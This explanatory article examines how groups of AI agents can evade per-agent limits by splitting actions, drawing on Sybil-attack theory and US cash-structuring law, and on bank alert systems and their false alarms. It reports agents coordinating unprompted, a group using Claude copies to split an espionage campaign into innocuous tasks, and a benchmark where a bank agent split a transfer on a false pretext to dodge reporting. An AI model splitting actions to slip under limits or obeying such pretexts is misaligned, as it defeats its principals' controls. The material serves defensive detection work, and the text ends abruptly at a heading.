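# Detecting coordinated limit evasion by groups of AI agents

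## Why a limit on each agent does not limit the group

In coordinated limit evasion, several AI agents split an action so that each stays within its own limit while the total exceeds what the limit was meant to allow. Suppose a company runs 50 purchasing agents and caps each at $100 a day. If all 50 spend up to the cap on the same day, the company pays $5,000. Its payment software allows this because it checks each purchase against the record of a single agent. If the company chose the cap because it could not afford to lose more than $500 in a day, the cap protects it against at most five faulty agents. Money launderers have used the same gap for decades by splitting cash deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report.

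An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as payments, requests or code changes, over many steps with little human input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop in which a language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model takes in the result and plans again. Many instances of one design can run at once, and each counts as an agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent or account acts.

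A per-agent limit caps each agent, account or run separately. For example, Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets the owner of a wallet that an agent pays from cap its spending per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets no caps, the default is 100 USDC a month. An aggregate limit caps the total for a group, a principal or a shared resource. OpenAI sets the rate limits on its models for each organisation and project, and Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes limits on requests and text per minute that also apply to a whole organisation. Fifty agents on one organisation's account therefore share one quota, but a single party that holds several organisations' accounts has a separate quota for each.

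Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a larger version of the purchasing case. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, where exposure means the part of a purchase that the owner cannot recover. An alert about rising prices made buying attractive to every agent at once. The checks on individual agents approved every purchase, but total exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. With ten agents, exposure stayed within the tolerance. It averaged 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Each additional agent added a little under 5% of the tolerance, so average exposure would reach the tolerance at about 21 agents.

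Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared ledger. Before a purchase goes through, software outside the agents' control estimates the likely loss and reserves it against three balances: the agent's, its workflow's and the owner's. The software refuses the purchase if any balance would exceed its budget. No simulated run with correct loss estimates exceeded the tolerance. When a simulated attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap, the per-agent checks let all of it through, while the ledger let through $459,000 however finely the attacker split it. The drawback was lost business, since the ledger let through only 14% of the purchases that the price alert set off. With an emergency stop that waited for losses to appear, a delay of 50 time steps let exposure reach 2.2 times the tolerance, because the purchases were already final.

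A simpler version of the idea covers agents that create other agents. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, a parent agent that delegates work to a child also gives it part of its own budget, so together they can't use more than the parent had. However, an early release accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by giving a child a negative share. The next release fixed this.

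Both designs work only if the operator knows which agents belong to whom. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler list authenticated principals among the assumptions behind the ledger's guarantee.

### Cheap identities and the Sybil attack

A company usually knows which agents are its own. A payment service or AI provider that is open to the public sees accounts, keys and names, and has to work out how many parties control them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows why this is hard in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store each other's files. These networks keep copies on several machines in case one fails or its owner cheats, but the copies protect nothing if the supposedly separate machines are really one. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence or resources by posing as many separate identities. Per-agent limits have the same weakness as the file copies, because a party with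 50 identities gets 50 times the limit.

Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name or cryptographic key that others see. Without a trusted authority to match identities to entities, an observer can accept a new identity only by testing it directly or by relying on already accepted identities to vouch for the new one.

In a direct test, the observer sets a task that one party should not be able to do twice at the same time, such as a computing puzzle with a deadline. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with ρ times that participant's resources can pass ρ times and hold ρ identities. If a laptop must be able to pass, someone with the computing power of 10,000 laptops can pose as 10,000 parties. The observer must also test everyone at once. Otherwise one machine can pass under any number of names, one after another.

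Vouching gives dishonest parties more ways to gain extra identities. If the observer accepts anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, then *q* dishonest parties can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. So can a smaller group with enough resources to pose as *q* parties. Even one weak party can gain extra identities if the honest participants test newcomers at different times, because it can show a different name to each group of *q* participants. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* set to ten, it obtains 100 identities.

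To rule all this out, every participant would need nearly the same resources, the whole system would have to test all identities at the same time, and it would have to require more vouchers than there are dishonest parties. Douceur concludes that large systems can't assume these conditions or create them.

The argument does not apply to systems that have a trusted authority. Douceur counts as authorities both companies that certify identities and the bodies that allocate internet addresses, which some systems rely on implicitly. The argument also concerns only proof that two identities belong to different parties. An observer may still find good evidence that they belong to the same party, from shared owners, payments, timing, infrastructure or behaviour. This inference is called linking, and most detection of coordinated evasion depends on it. Linking finds only connections that leave traces,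 so a failure to link two accounts is weak evidence that they are independent.

AI agents remove most of the obstacles that used to keep such schemes small. A launderer with many depositors has to recruit them, pay them and trust them to keep quiet. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, contrasts collusion among people, which requires willing participants, with a Sybil attack using agents, which requires only enough computing power. An operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, start thousands of copies at once and have them all act for one principal. A platform could make new identities wait before they gain any influence, but *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes such a rule for shared knowledge bases, rates it a weak barrier against a patient adversary.

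When new identities are easy to create, an agent can easily abandon an old one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets in which an agent can build up a reputation, cheat once for a large gain and return under a new name. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, identify the same problem with penalties, because a developer can slightly alter a sanctioned agent and redeploy it with a clean record.

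In early 2026, the security company Wiz examined an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had no rate limit on registration and no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. This isn't evidence that the owners were evading anything, but a per-agent limit would have done little to restrict each owner's total activity. With a quota of 100 posts a day for each agent, the average owner could have made 8,800.

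It is not obvious what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in models from other companies to help. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, depending on whether one counts shared goals or programs. The paper, which is about legal liability, treats tying each action to a human principal as a separate and more tractable task. That task matters most for spending and usage limits, because a cap on the principal holds however one counts the copies.

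### Three situations with the same total

Suppose that a payment provider, not the company, set the cap of $100 a day, and that the provider's records show 50 agents spending $100 each. At least three explanations are consistent with these records.

The principal may have divided a $5,000 purchase into 50 smaller ones and directed the agents to make them, because the provider would have stopped a single purchase of that size. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) gives an example from hacking. A group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to break an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and had other copies of Claude carry them out.

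The agents may instead have coordinated without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's isolated test agents did in 2026. The principal may then be unaware of the coordination, and may be the party the limit was meant to protect. Anderson argues more broadly that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, so checking each agent does not establish that the group is safe.

The agents may instead have acted independently, for example if all 50 saw the same discount and bought. Reid and colleagues call this "correlated decision-making at scale", and it happened in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation before any attacker entered it. It is not evasion, because nobody spread the purchases out to get around a limit, but the group still spends the same amount of money.

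Some evidence suggests that this innocent kind of agreement is common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. The payments, deletions and messages the agents produced depended far more on the task than on the individual agent. In one of the tests, when agents working on different tasks came across the same malicious instruction planted in a shared resource, on average 84% of them took the same outward action. These were benchmark tasks, so the exact share may differ in live businesses. Still, a monitor that treats similar behaviour as a sign of conspiracy will flag many agents that have never exchanged a message.

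The totals cannot show which explanation is true, and closer inspection of the actions may not either. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves a related result about reports from AI agents. No method that looks only at the reports can always distinguish independent observations from reworkings of a single one, because identical reports can come from independent observers and very different reports can come from the same observation. Distinguishing them reliably requires outside information, such as who owns the agents or whether they communicated.

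How much this matters depends on what the provider wants to do. An aggregate cap of $1,000 would stop the eleventh purchase in all three situations, so the provider would not need to know the cause. It would need to know the cause before closing accounts, because a customer who split a purchase on purpose has broken the rules, a customer whose agents conspired has a malfunction to repair, and a customer whose agents all responded to the same discount has done nothing wrong. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing coordination in general would also discourage useful cooperation between agents.

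### False alarms and the base rate

An alert is a case that a monitor passes to a reviewer, and a false positive is an alert on innocent activity. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are wrong, which is usually much larger when evasion is rare. The share of alerts that are correct is the monitor's precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly evasive before any screening. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of evasive cases that the monitor catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

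precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 agents, 100 are evasive. A monitor catches 90% of the evasive agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alerts, 90 are correct, a precision of about 8%. A reviewer will open about eleven innocent cases for every evasive one, even though the monitor wrongly flags only about 1% of innocent agents. The alerts still help reviewers choose which agents to investigate, since a flagged agent is about 80 times as likely to be evasive as one picked at random. But too many are false to justify closing accounts automatically.

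Even if the monitor caught all 100 evaders, its precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%, and a tenfold increase in the number of evasive agents would have about the same effect. In practice, a stricter alarm usually misses more evaders. If the operator tightened it until it caught 60 evaders and flagged 0.05% of innocent agents, there would be about 50 false alerts and slightly more than half of all alerts would be correct, but the monitor would miss 40 evaders instead of 10.

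This arithmetic assumes that the monitor scores agents one at a time. A monitor can also score whole groups, which gives it more evidence per case, but it will then raise a false alarm when a group of agents reacts to the same price alert without coordinating.

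## The $10,000 cash report and the crime of splitting deposits

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to file a currency transaction report with the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Investigators can search these reports when they look into tax evasion or other crimes, but a report is not an accusation, and customers may deposit as much cash as they like. The threshold limits only how much cash a person can move without a report.

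Because the threshold is public, anyone who wants to avoid a report knows how small to keep each deposit. Splitting a transaction for this purpose is called structuring. When it involves several people or accounts, it is called smurfing, and the people are called smurfs. By the mid-1980s the practice had become a problem for the 1970 act, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025). The paper notes that some smurfs do not know they are helping to launder money. It also describes a trade-off for the launderer, because smaller transactions attract less attention but cost more to organise. Someone with $100,000 in cash needs at least ten deposits to avoid a report, and has to arrange and keep track of each one. Knowing the exact threshold lets the launderer make as few deposits as possible.

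In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits in order to avoid a report, a practice called structuring. US banks must also add up deposits that they know belong together.

### Adding up a day's deposits

The duty to add up deposits began as an instruction on the report form. A notice to brokers from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, describes how the Treasury wrote it into the regulations in 1987. The current rule is 31 CFR 1010.313, and eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the full text. A bank applies it as follows:

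1. It treats all its domestic branches as one bank.
2. It takes one business day at a time. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so the bank adds Saturday's cash to Monday's.
3. It totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately.
4. It combines the transactions that it knows are "by or on behalf of" the same person.
5. It files a report if either of that person's totals is more than $10,000.

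Suppose Victor has $15,000 in cash and gives it to four people, who deposit it at three branches of one bank on the same Tuesday. Ana deposits $4,500 and Ben $4,000 at the first branch, Carla deposits $3,500 at the second, and Dev deposits $3,000 at the third. None of them makes any other cash deposit that day.

| What the bank knows | Largest total for one person | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|
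| Nothing about Victor | $4,500 | No |
| Ana and Ben act for Victor | $8,500 | No |
| Ana, Ben and Carla act for Victor | $12,000 | Yes |
| All four act for Victor | $15,000 | Yes |

The deposits are the same in every row, and using three branches doesn't help Victor. Only the bank's knowledge of the principal changes the outcome. The bank would have an obvious reason to connect the deposits if all four people paid into an account in Victor's name, but it would need other evidence if each used a personal account.

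Even a bank that knew everything about Victor would not always have to file a cash report. If Carla and Dev used a second bank, the first would receive $8,500 and the second $6,500, and neither total would reach the threshold. The same would happen if Carla and Dev went to the first bank on Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

A close connection between two depositors isn't enough either. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012) answers a bank's question about a married couple who shared a personal account and could both sign for a business account. The wife deposited $4,000 in the joint account, and the husband deposited $7,000 in the business account the same day. The deposits came to $11,000, but assuming the business was a separate legal entity, the bank did not have to combine them because they were not made by or on behalf of the same person. A monitor that linked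 accounts by shared owners and timing would probably have combined the two deposits.

The bank rule does not define knowledge. Under the casino rule, in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a casino counts as knowing about a set of transactions if any employee learns of them while doing their job, including by examining the casino's books, records or logs.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The ban on structuring, section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, covers much of what the aggregation rule leaves out. It forbids causing a bank to file no report, or a false or incomplete one, in order to evade the reporting rules. It also forbids structuring a transaction, or helping someone else structure one, for the same purpose. The Treasury's definition of structuring, which its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, restates in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*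 (2025), includes people acting alone or together, with any amount of cash, at one or more institutions and on one or more days. If Victor used two banks to avoid a report, neither bank would have to file one, but Victor would still have committed a crime.

The deposits alone do not establish guilt. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday may earn $9,000 a week. Another may have earned $18,000 and held half back until Monday to avoid a report. The bank might see similar deposits from both, but only the second shopkeeper broke the law.

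In a structuring case, the government has to prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's audit *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

In January 1994, the Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that, because the law punished only "willful" structuring, the government also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Under this ruling, a shopkeeper who learned from a bank teller that large deposits lead to a government report, and started bringing in $9,000 at a time to avoid the attention, was not guilty if he didn't suspect that this was a crime. Later that year Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring, which made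 the same conduct criminal even if every dollar was lawful income.

A test of intent would also distinguish an owner who split a purchase among 50 agents from one whose agents all responded to the same discount. But payment records do not show intent, so investigators have to infer it, as US tax investigators often did from the pattern of deposits alone.

### Seizures from small businesses

The government can prosecute a person for structuring deposits and also take the money. In civil forfeiture, it brings the case against the property and does not have to convict the owner. Investigators need probable cause to seize the money. To keep it, the government has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

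Between the fiscal years 2012 and 2015, the criminal investigation division of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized $130.6 million through civil forfeiture in 649 investigations where structuring was the main ground. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the division justified these seizures mainly by patterns of bank transactions. In most cases, agents interviewed the owners only after the seizure, asking why the deposits followed that pattern and whether the owners knew the law.

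The auditors examined roughly 300 cases, according to Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports that in 83% of the investigations, the money came from a legal source and the auditors identified no tax violation. In another 7.5%, the source was legal but there was a tax violation, and 9.4% involved illegal activity or an illegal source. These percentages fit a total of about 278 cases, so they probably leave out some of the sample.

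The 83% corresponds to 231 cases, in which the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Most of the people affected ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and petrol stations. Techdirt reports that such businesses accounted for 210 of the 252 cases with a legal source of funds.

In 54 investigations the owner offered what TIGTA considered a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered it. In 37 investigations the government appeared to have used an offer not to prosecute to settle the forfeiture case. A business's risk may have depended on its location, because five of the division's 25 field offices conducted 45% of the investigations that led to seizures.

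The division's manual describes the forfeiture programme as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises. By that standard the seizures had a precision of about 9%, or 17% counting the tax violations. The 9% figure is little better than the 8% in the hypothetical agent population with a 1% false-positive rate, but those alerts only led to reviews, while here the government took the money first. The audit covered only businesses whose money the IRS had seized, so it can't be used to calculate the false-positive rate. That would also require the number of innocent businesses with similar deposits that investigators left alone.

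The IRS used a different standard. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, who led the division, told the auditors that the law makes no distinction between legal and illegal sources of money. By that standard, flagging someone who split deposits of lawful money to avoid a report was a correct detection. Some of the 231 cases were probably of this kind, though we cannot tell how many from the breakdown by source of funds. The auditors and the IRS therefore disagreed partly about accuracy and partly about what the programme was supposed to detect.

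The IRS had changed its policy by the time the audit appeared. In October 2014 it stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring unless there were exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it dropped to 22 in 2015.

An agency can reverse its own policy, so some members of Congress wanted a limit in law. Money Laundering News (2017) describes the RESPECT Act, a bipartisan bill to restrict IRS forfeitures where structuring was the only offence. Congress enacted such a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring is still illegal even when the money is lawful, but the IRS may now seize property for it only if the property came from an illegal source or the structuring was meant to conceal another crime. The owner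 can also ask for a prompt court hearing.

### Deposits near the threshold in 2026

Banks also have to file suspicious activity reports, which, unlike currency transaction reports, require a judgement about the customer. A bank must file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involving at least $5,000 is meant to evade the reporting rules. A cautious bank therefore had an obvious reason to report any customer who regularly deposited slightly less than $10,000.

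In October 2025 FinCEN and four other federal agencies told banks that a transaction or series of transactions at or near $10,000 does not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has some reason to suspect evasion. They also said that banks do not have to document a decision not to file. Banks must still have a programme designed to detect structuring, and may keep using automated monitoring, which often relies on secret alert thresholds.

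The Treasury issued the guidance largely to reduce the cost of false alarms. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, Under Secretary John Hurley said it was inefficient and unnecessary for banks to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for suspected structuring. The guidance should reduce that burden, but banks are now less likely to report a launderer whose only visible trace is a run of deposits near $10,000.

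The threshold for currency transaction reports was still $10,000 in mid-September 2026, though several proposals would raise it. In January the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 24 for the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. The bill would raise the threshold to $30,000 and require an update every five years. Supporters also tried to attach the increase to the annual defence bill, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*, but the version the House passed in July contained no financial provisions.

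The Treasury might raise the threshold without Congress. In July, FinCEN director Andrea Gacki told lawmakers that senior officials might take steps to do so, though a pending rule proposal did not include the change (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

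FinCEN has instead lowered the threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. Blankenship (2026) explains in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Moving $100,000 through these businesses without a report would take at least 101 transactions, compared with ten under the ordinary threshold and four under a $30,000 threshold. A lower threshold makes evasion more work but also brings in many more reports about ordinary customers. The extra work deters people more than it would deter software that can make 101 payments as easily as ten.

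### An AI agent that split a transfer

Banks and payment companies have begun to use AI agents for some of the work these rules require, so a launderer might persuade the bank's own agent to do the splitting. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this among many other failures. The benchmark has 31 simulated financial workplaces with 107 planted weaknesses, and includes 856 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. Each agent works with a database and a set of tools, and an attack succeeds if the agent takes a forbidden action, whatever it writes in its reply.

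In one scenario, the agent reviews international transfers for a bank. Part of its job is to stop customers from splitting large transfers to avoid a reporting threshold, but one of its own tools splits transfers. The attacker tries to get the agent to use this tool on a transfer that the bank would otherwise have to report.

Yang and colleagues report a "100% trigger rate" for the splitting attack. In their example, the agent accepted a false pretext and split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten equal parts. They do not state which models or how many attempts the figure covers, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would do this. Across the benchmark, the average attack success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max. Developers have since released newer versions of many of the ten models tested.

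The agents did better when a request broke an explicit numerical rule. In a loan scenario, an agent refused to approve 1.5 million yuan because the applicant's income allowed only 225,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to enforce rules with clear numerical thresholds. Structuring is harder to catch with such rules because each part of a split transfer can stay under the threshold.

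Separate safety models that screened the requests were too inaccurate to solve the problem. LLaMA Guard 4 caught the most attacks (61%) but also flagged 30% of the legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 490 of its alerts would be correct. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of the legitimate requests (44%) than of the attacks (37%), so a request it flagged was less likely than average to be an attack.

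A simpler check would probably work better for the transfer in the example. All ten parts came from one request at one bank, so software outside the agent's control could add them up and apply the reporting threshold to the total, as the aggregation rule does for cash. The software would not have to judge whether the pretext was true. If the attacker instead sent the ten parts through different customers' accounts, the software would first have to link them.

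## Bank alert systems and their false alarms

Software that adds up the cash in one account can pick out customers who deserve a closer look, although it cannot identify who is behind the deposits. In transaction monitoring, a bank's software automatically screens payments and raises alerts for people to review. Some alerts become suspicious activity reports. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

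### From a deposit to a police search

Suppose Nina, who runs a small catering business, deposits $9,500 in cash at a US bank. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, describes the process that follows.

The bank's existing profile of Nina includes her line of business and the amount of cash it expects her to handle. The software may also compare her deposits with her own history or with similar businesses. History alone can mislead, because a customer's usual activity may be unusual for its type of business. For example, a cheque-cashing shop should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, so large deposits are unusual even if the shop has always made them.

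Each rule in the software describes a pattern that launderers tend to produce. If Nina's deposits match one, the software raises an alert, and an analyst looks through her account, her customer file and public sources. The analyst may find a harmless explanation and dismiss the alert. Otherwise a manager or committee decides whether to file a report. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, and the FFIEC calls the decision "inherently subjective".

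The bank has 30 days to file the report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the alert appears, because an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger an alert. The report goes into a FinCEN database that 464 government agencies can search directly. The law forbids the bank from telling Nina about the report. If the pattern continues, the bank can review her account after 90 days and file again.

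### A rule with a ten-day window

Banks keep their exact rules secret, but FFIEC gives examples of common filters. One picks out cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. Another picks out smaller deposits, such as $3,000 each, that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. A hypothetical rule built from similar parts checks every customer each evening, looks back over ten days, and raises an alert if all of the following are true:

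- The customer's cash deposits total more than $25,000.
- At least three of the deposits were between $7,000 and $10,000.
- The total is more than 1.5 times what the customer's profile predicts.

| Customer | Cash deposits in ten days | Total | Predicted total | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launderer using one account | $9,000, $8,500, $9,200 | $26,700 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Nina, after a food festival | $8,000, $9,500, $8,800 | $26,300 | $10,000 | Yes |
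| Busy restaurant | Five of $9,000 | $45,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Launderer making smaller deposits | Four of $6,500 | $26,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Each of three smurfs | One of about $9,000 | About $9,000 | $2,000 | No |

The ten days form a rolling window, which moves forward one day at a time. If the bank used fixed periods instead, such as 1–10 March and 11–20 March, deposits on 8, 10 and 12 March would fall into two periods and might not trigger the rule.

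Nina's alert is a false positive, and her deposits look much like the launderer's. The profile prevents an alert on the restaurant, but it would also prevent one on a launderer who owned a restaurant. The launderer making $6,500 deposits would trigger the $30,000 filter with a fifth deposit within 15 days. The smurfs would trigger neither rule, because each has made only one deposit. To catch them, the bank would need a rule that applies to the group as a whole.

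### Choosing the threshold

A bank can check whether $25,000 is the right threshold by having analysts review a sample of cases just above and just below it. If they report almost none of the alerts just above $25,000, the bank can raise the threshold and miss few cases worth reporting. If they find that many customers just below $25,000, who would not normally trigger an alert, should be reported, the threshold is too high.

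From 2007 to 2012, U.S. Bank sampled cases below its alert thresholds and found that it was missing a lot of suspicious activity. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), on average half the cases tested in the year to November 2011 led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives the usual range as 25% to 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had capped the number of alerts to suit a staff of about 30 investigators. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead of lowering the thresholds.

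To keep the number of alerts down, the bank also suppressed new ones on any account that had produced an alert in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. In one 2013 review of wire transfers, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of whom may have been counted twice, and the bank examined fewer than 100 of them.

When the bank later reviewed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 additional reports, a yield of about 9%. That yield is far below the 50% from the earlier samples, perhaps because those samples came from just below the thresholds, while the later review also included weaker cases. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay $598 million in penalties.

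Even a bank that tests its alert threshold honestly learns little about accounts far below it. Suppose the bank draws 300 accounts at random from a million that raised no alert, and analysts find nothing suspicious in any of them. At 95% confidence, the share of suspicious accounts could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 accounts. A larger sample would narrow the range, but analysts looking at one account at a time could still miss smurfs.

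A bank can measure how many of its alerts lead to reports, but not what share of launderers it catches. A company that monitors AI agents could partly estimate the share of evasive agents it catches by running its own evasive test agents, though this would cover only the kinds of evasion it had thought of.

### Testing whether a secret threshold has leaked

Launderers who learn a bank's secret thresholds can stay below them, and bank employees have sometimes helped launderers. Jensen and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Danish bank Spar Nord, developed a test for whether thresholds have leaked. If launderers know a threshold, unusually many transactions should fall just below it and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

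The test groups transactions by size and fits a smooth curve to the groups far from the threshold. The curve estimates how many transactions there would be near the threshold if nobody were avoiding it. The test then calculates

*ζ* = (observed − expected, below the threshold) + (expected − observed, above the threshold),

where each quantity is a share of all transactions. A result clearly above zero suggests smurfing. To allow for chance, Jensen and colleagues repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and looked for a result above zero in at least 95% of them.

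They applied the test to two types of transaction at Spar Nord, which had about 440,000 clients. The 2019 data included about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of the other. They did not disclose the types, to protect the thresholds. No version of the test found smurfing in either type.

The bank later removed the threshold for the less common type, which allowed a second check. If launderers had been keeping transactions just below it, the mix of transaction sizes should have changed afterwards. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month under the threshold with the same period a year later and found no significant difference.

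These results are evidence against a large leak, but the test could have missed a small one. In simulations, it always detected smurfing when launderers split 0.5% of transactions. When they split 0.1%, it missed the smurfing in the smaller data set (49 split transactions), but two of three versions detected it in the larger one.

The test may also have been less sensitive on the real data. For the less common type, one version gave a result of −3.2%, compared with −0.5% in simulated data without smurfing, so the curve probably fitted the real transactions less well. Splitting 0.5% of the simulated transactions raised the result by only about 1.5 percentage points, an increase that would have left the real result well below zero.

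The test also assumes that launderers go as close to the threshold as they can to avoid extra transactions. It would miss launderers who did not know the threshold or who stayed far below it, and AI agents could stay far below it with little extra effort.

### How often alerts and reports lead to anything

The best-known figures on alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that considers the current rules outdated. The data are from 2017, so they may not describe banks' present software. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, measured how often law enforcement agencies opened the reports that banks file on cash transactions.

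| Measure | Result | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports per alert | About 4% | 16 million alerts in 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| Suspicious activity reports that police followed up | 4% | Reports at the median bank that kept track | Bank Policy Institute |
| Cash reports that police followed up | 0.44% | Reports at the average bank that kept track | Bank Policy Institute |
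| Cash reports opened through FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 | 5.4% | 167 million filed in the same ten years | GAO |
| Cash reports opened by any recorded route in 2023 | Under 3% | The same 167 million | GAO |
| IRS criminal investigations that began with a report | 11.7% | Investigations opened in fiscal 2025 | FinCEN |
| IRS criminal investigations with a report on the main subject | 88.6% | Investigations opened in fiscal 2025 | FinCEN |

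The survey's figures give 25 alerts per suspicious activity report and, at the median bank, 25 reports per police follow-up. A bank with both ratios would review 625 alerts for each report that led the police to contact it. The second ratio understates how much the police use the reports, because officers can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

About 96% of alerts in the survey did not produce a report, which is close to the common claim that 95% of alerts are false positives. However, a dismissed alert is not always false, since the customer may be a launderer with a good cover story. Several alerts can also contribute to one report.

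A report also doesn't show that an alert was right. Baer (2017), in testimony to a House committee, said that compliance officers have strong incentives to file "defensive" reports, which protect the bank if a customer turns out to be a criminal. Even if banks classified every alert correctly, 96% would be the share of alerts that were wrong, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of all innocent customers who trigger an alert.

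GAO's figures on cash reports are imprecise. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading them, and each counts as opened. Investigators can also read some details on a search page without the system recording it. Still, these errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion that agencies never look at most cash reports.

The IRS figures show that reports rarely start an investigation, but nearly every investigation involves some. The reports may not have been useful each time, because anyone who handles a lot of cash will appear in cash reports. In FinCEN's own survey, 86% of the database users who responded said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. But GAO found that only 2% to 10% of users answered these surveys between 2018 and 2022, and those who find the data useful may be more likely to answer.

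In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Anthony (2026) argues that reports mostly help after the police already suspect someone, when the police could get a warrant instead. Anthony estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025 and that about 308 of them began with a report of some kind, including the 275 in the title that began with a suspicious activity report. These figures exclude investigations by the FBI and other agencies.

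GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies partly supports Anthony. An estimated 91% of agencies could have used bank records in place of cash reports, and 51% could have done so about as efficiently. But about three quarters said it was very important that cash reports provided unique information about accounts. Investigators can make little use of a warrant for bank records if they do not know which bank to ask.

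### The costs of mistakes

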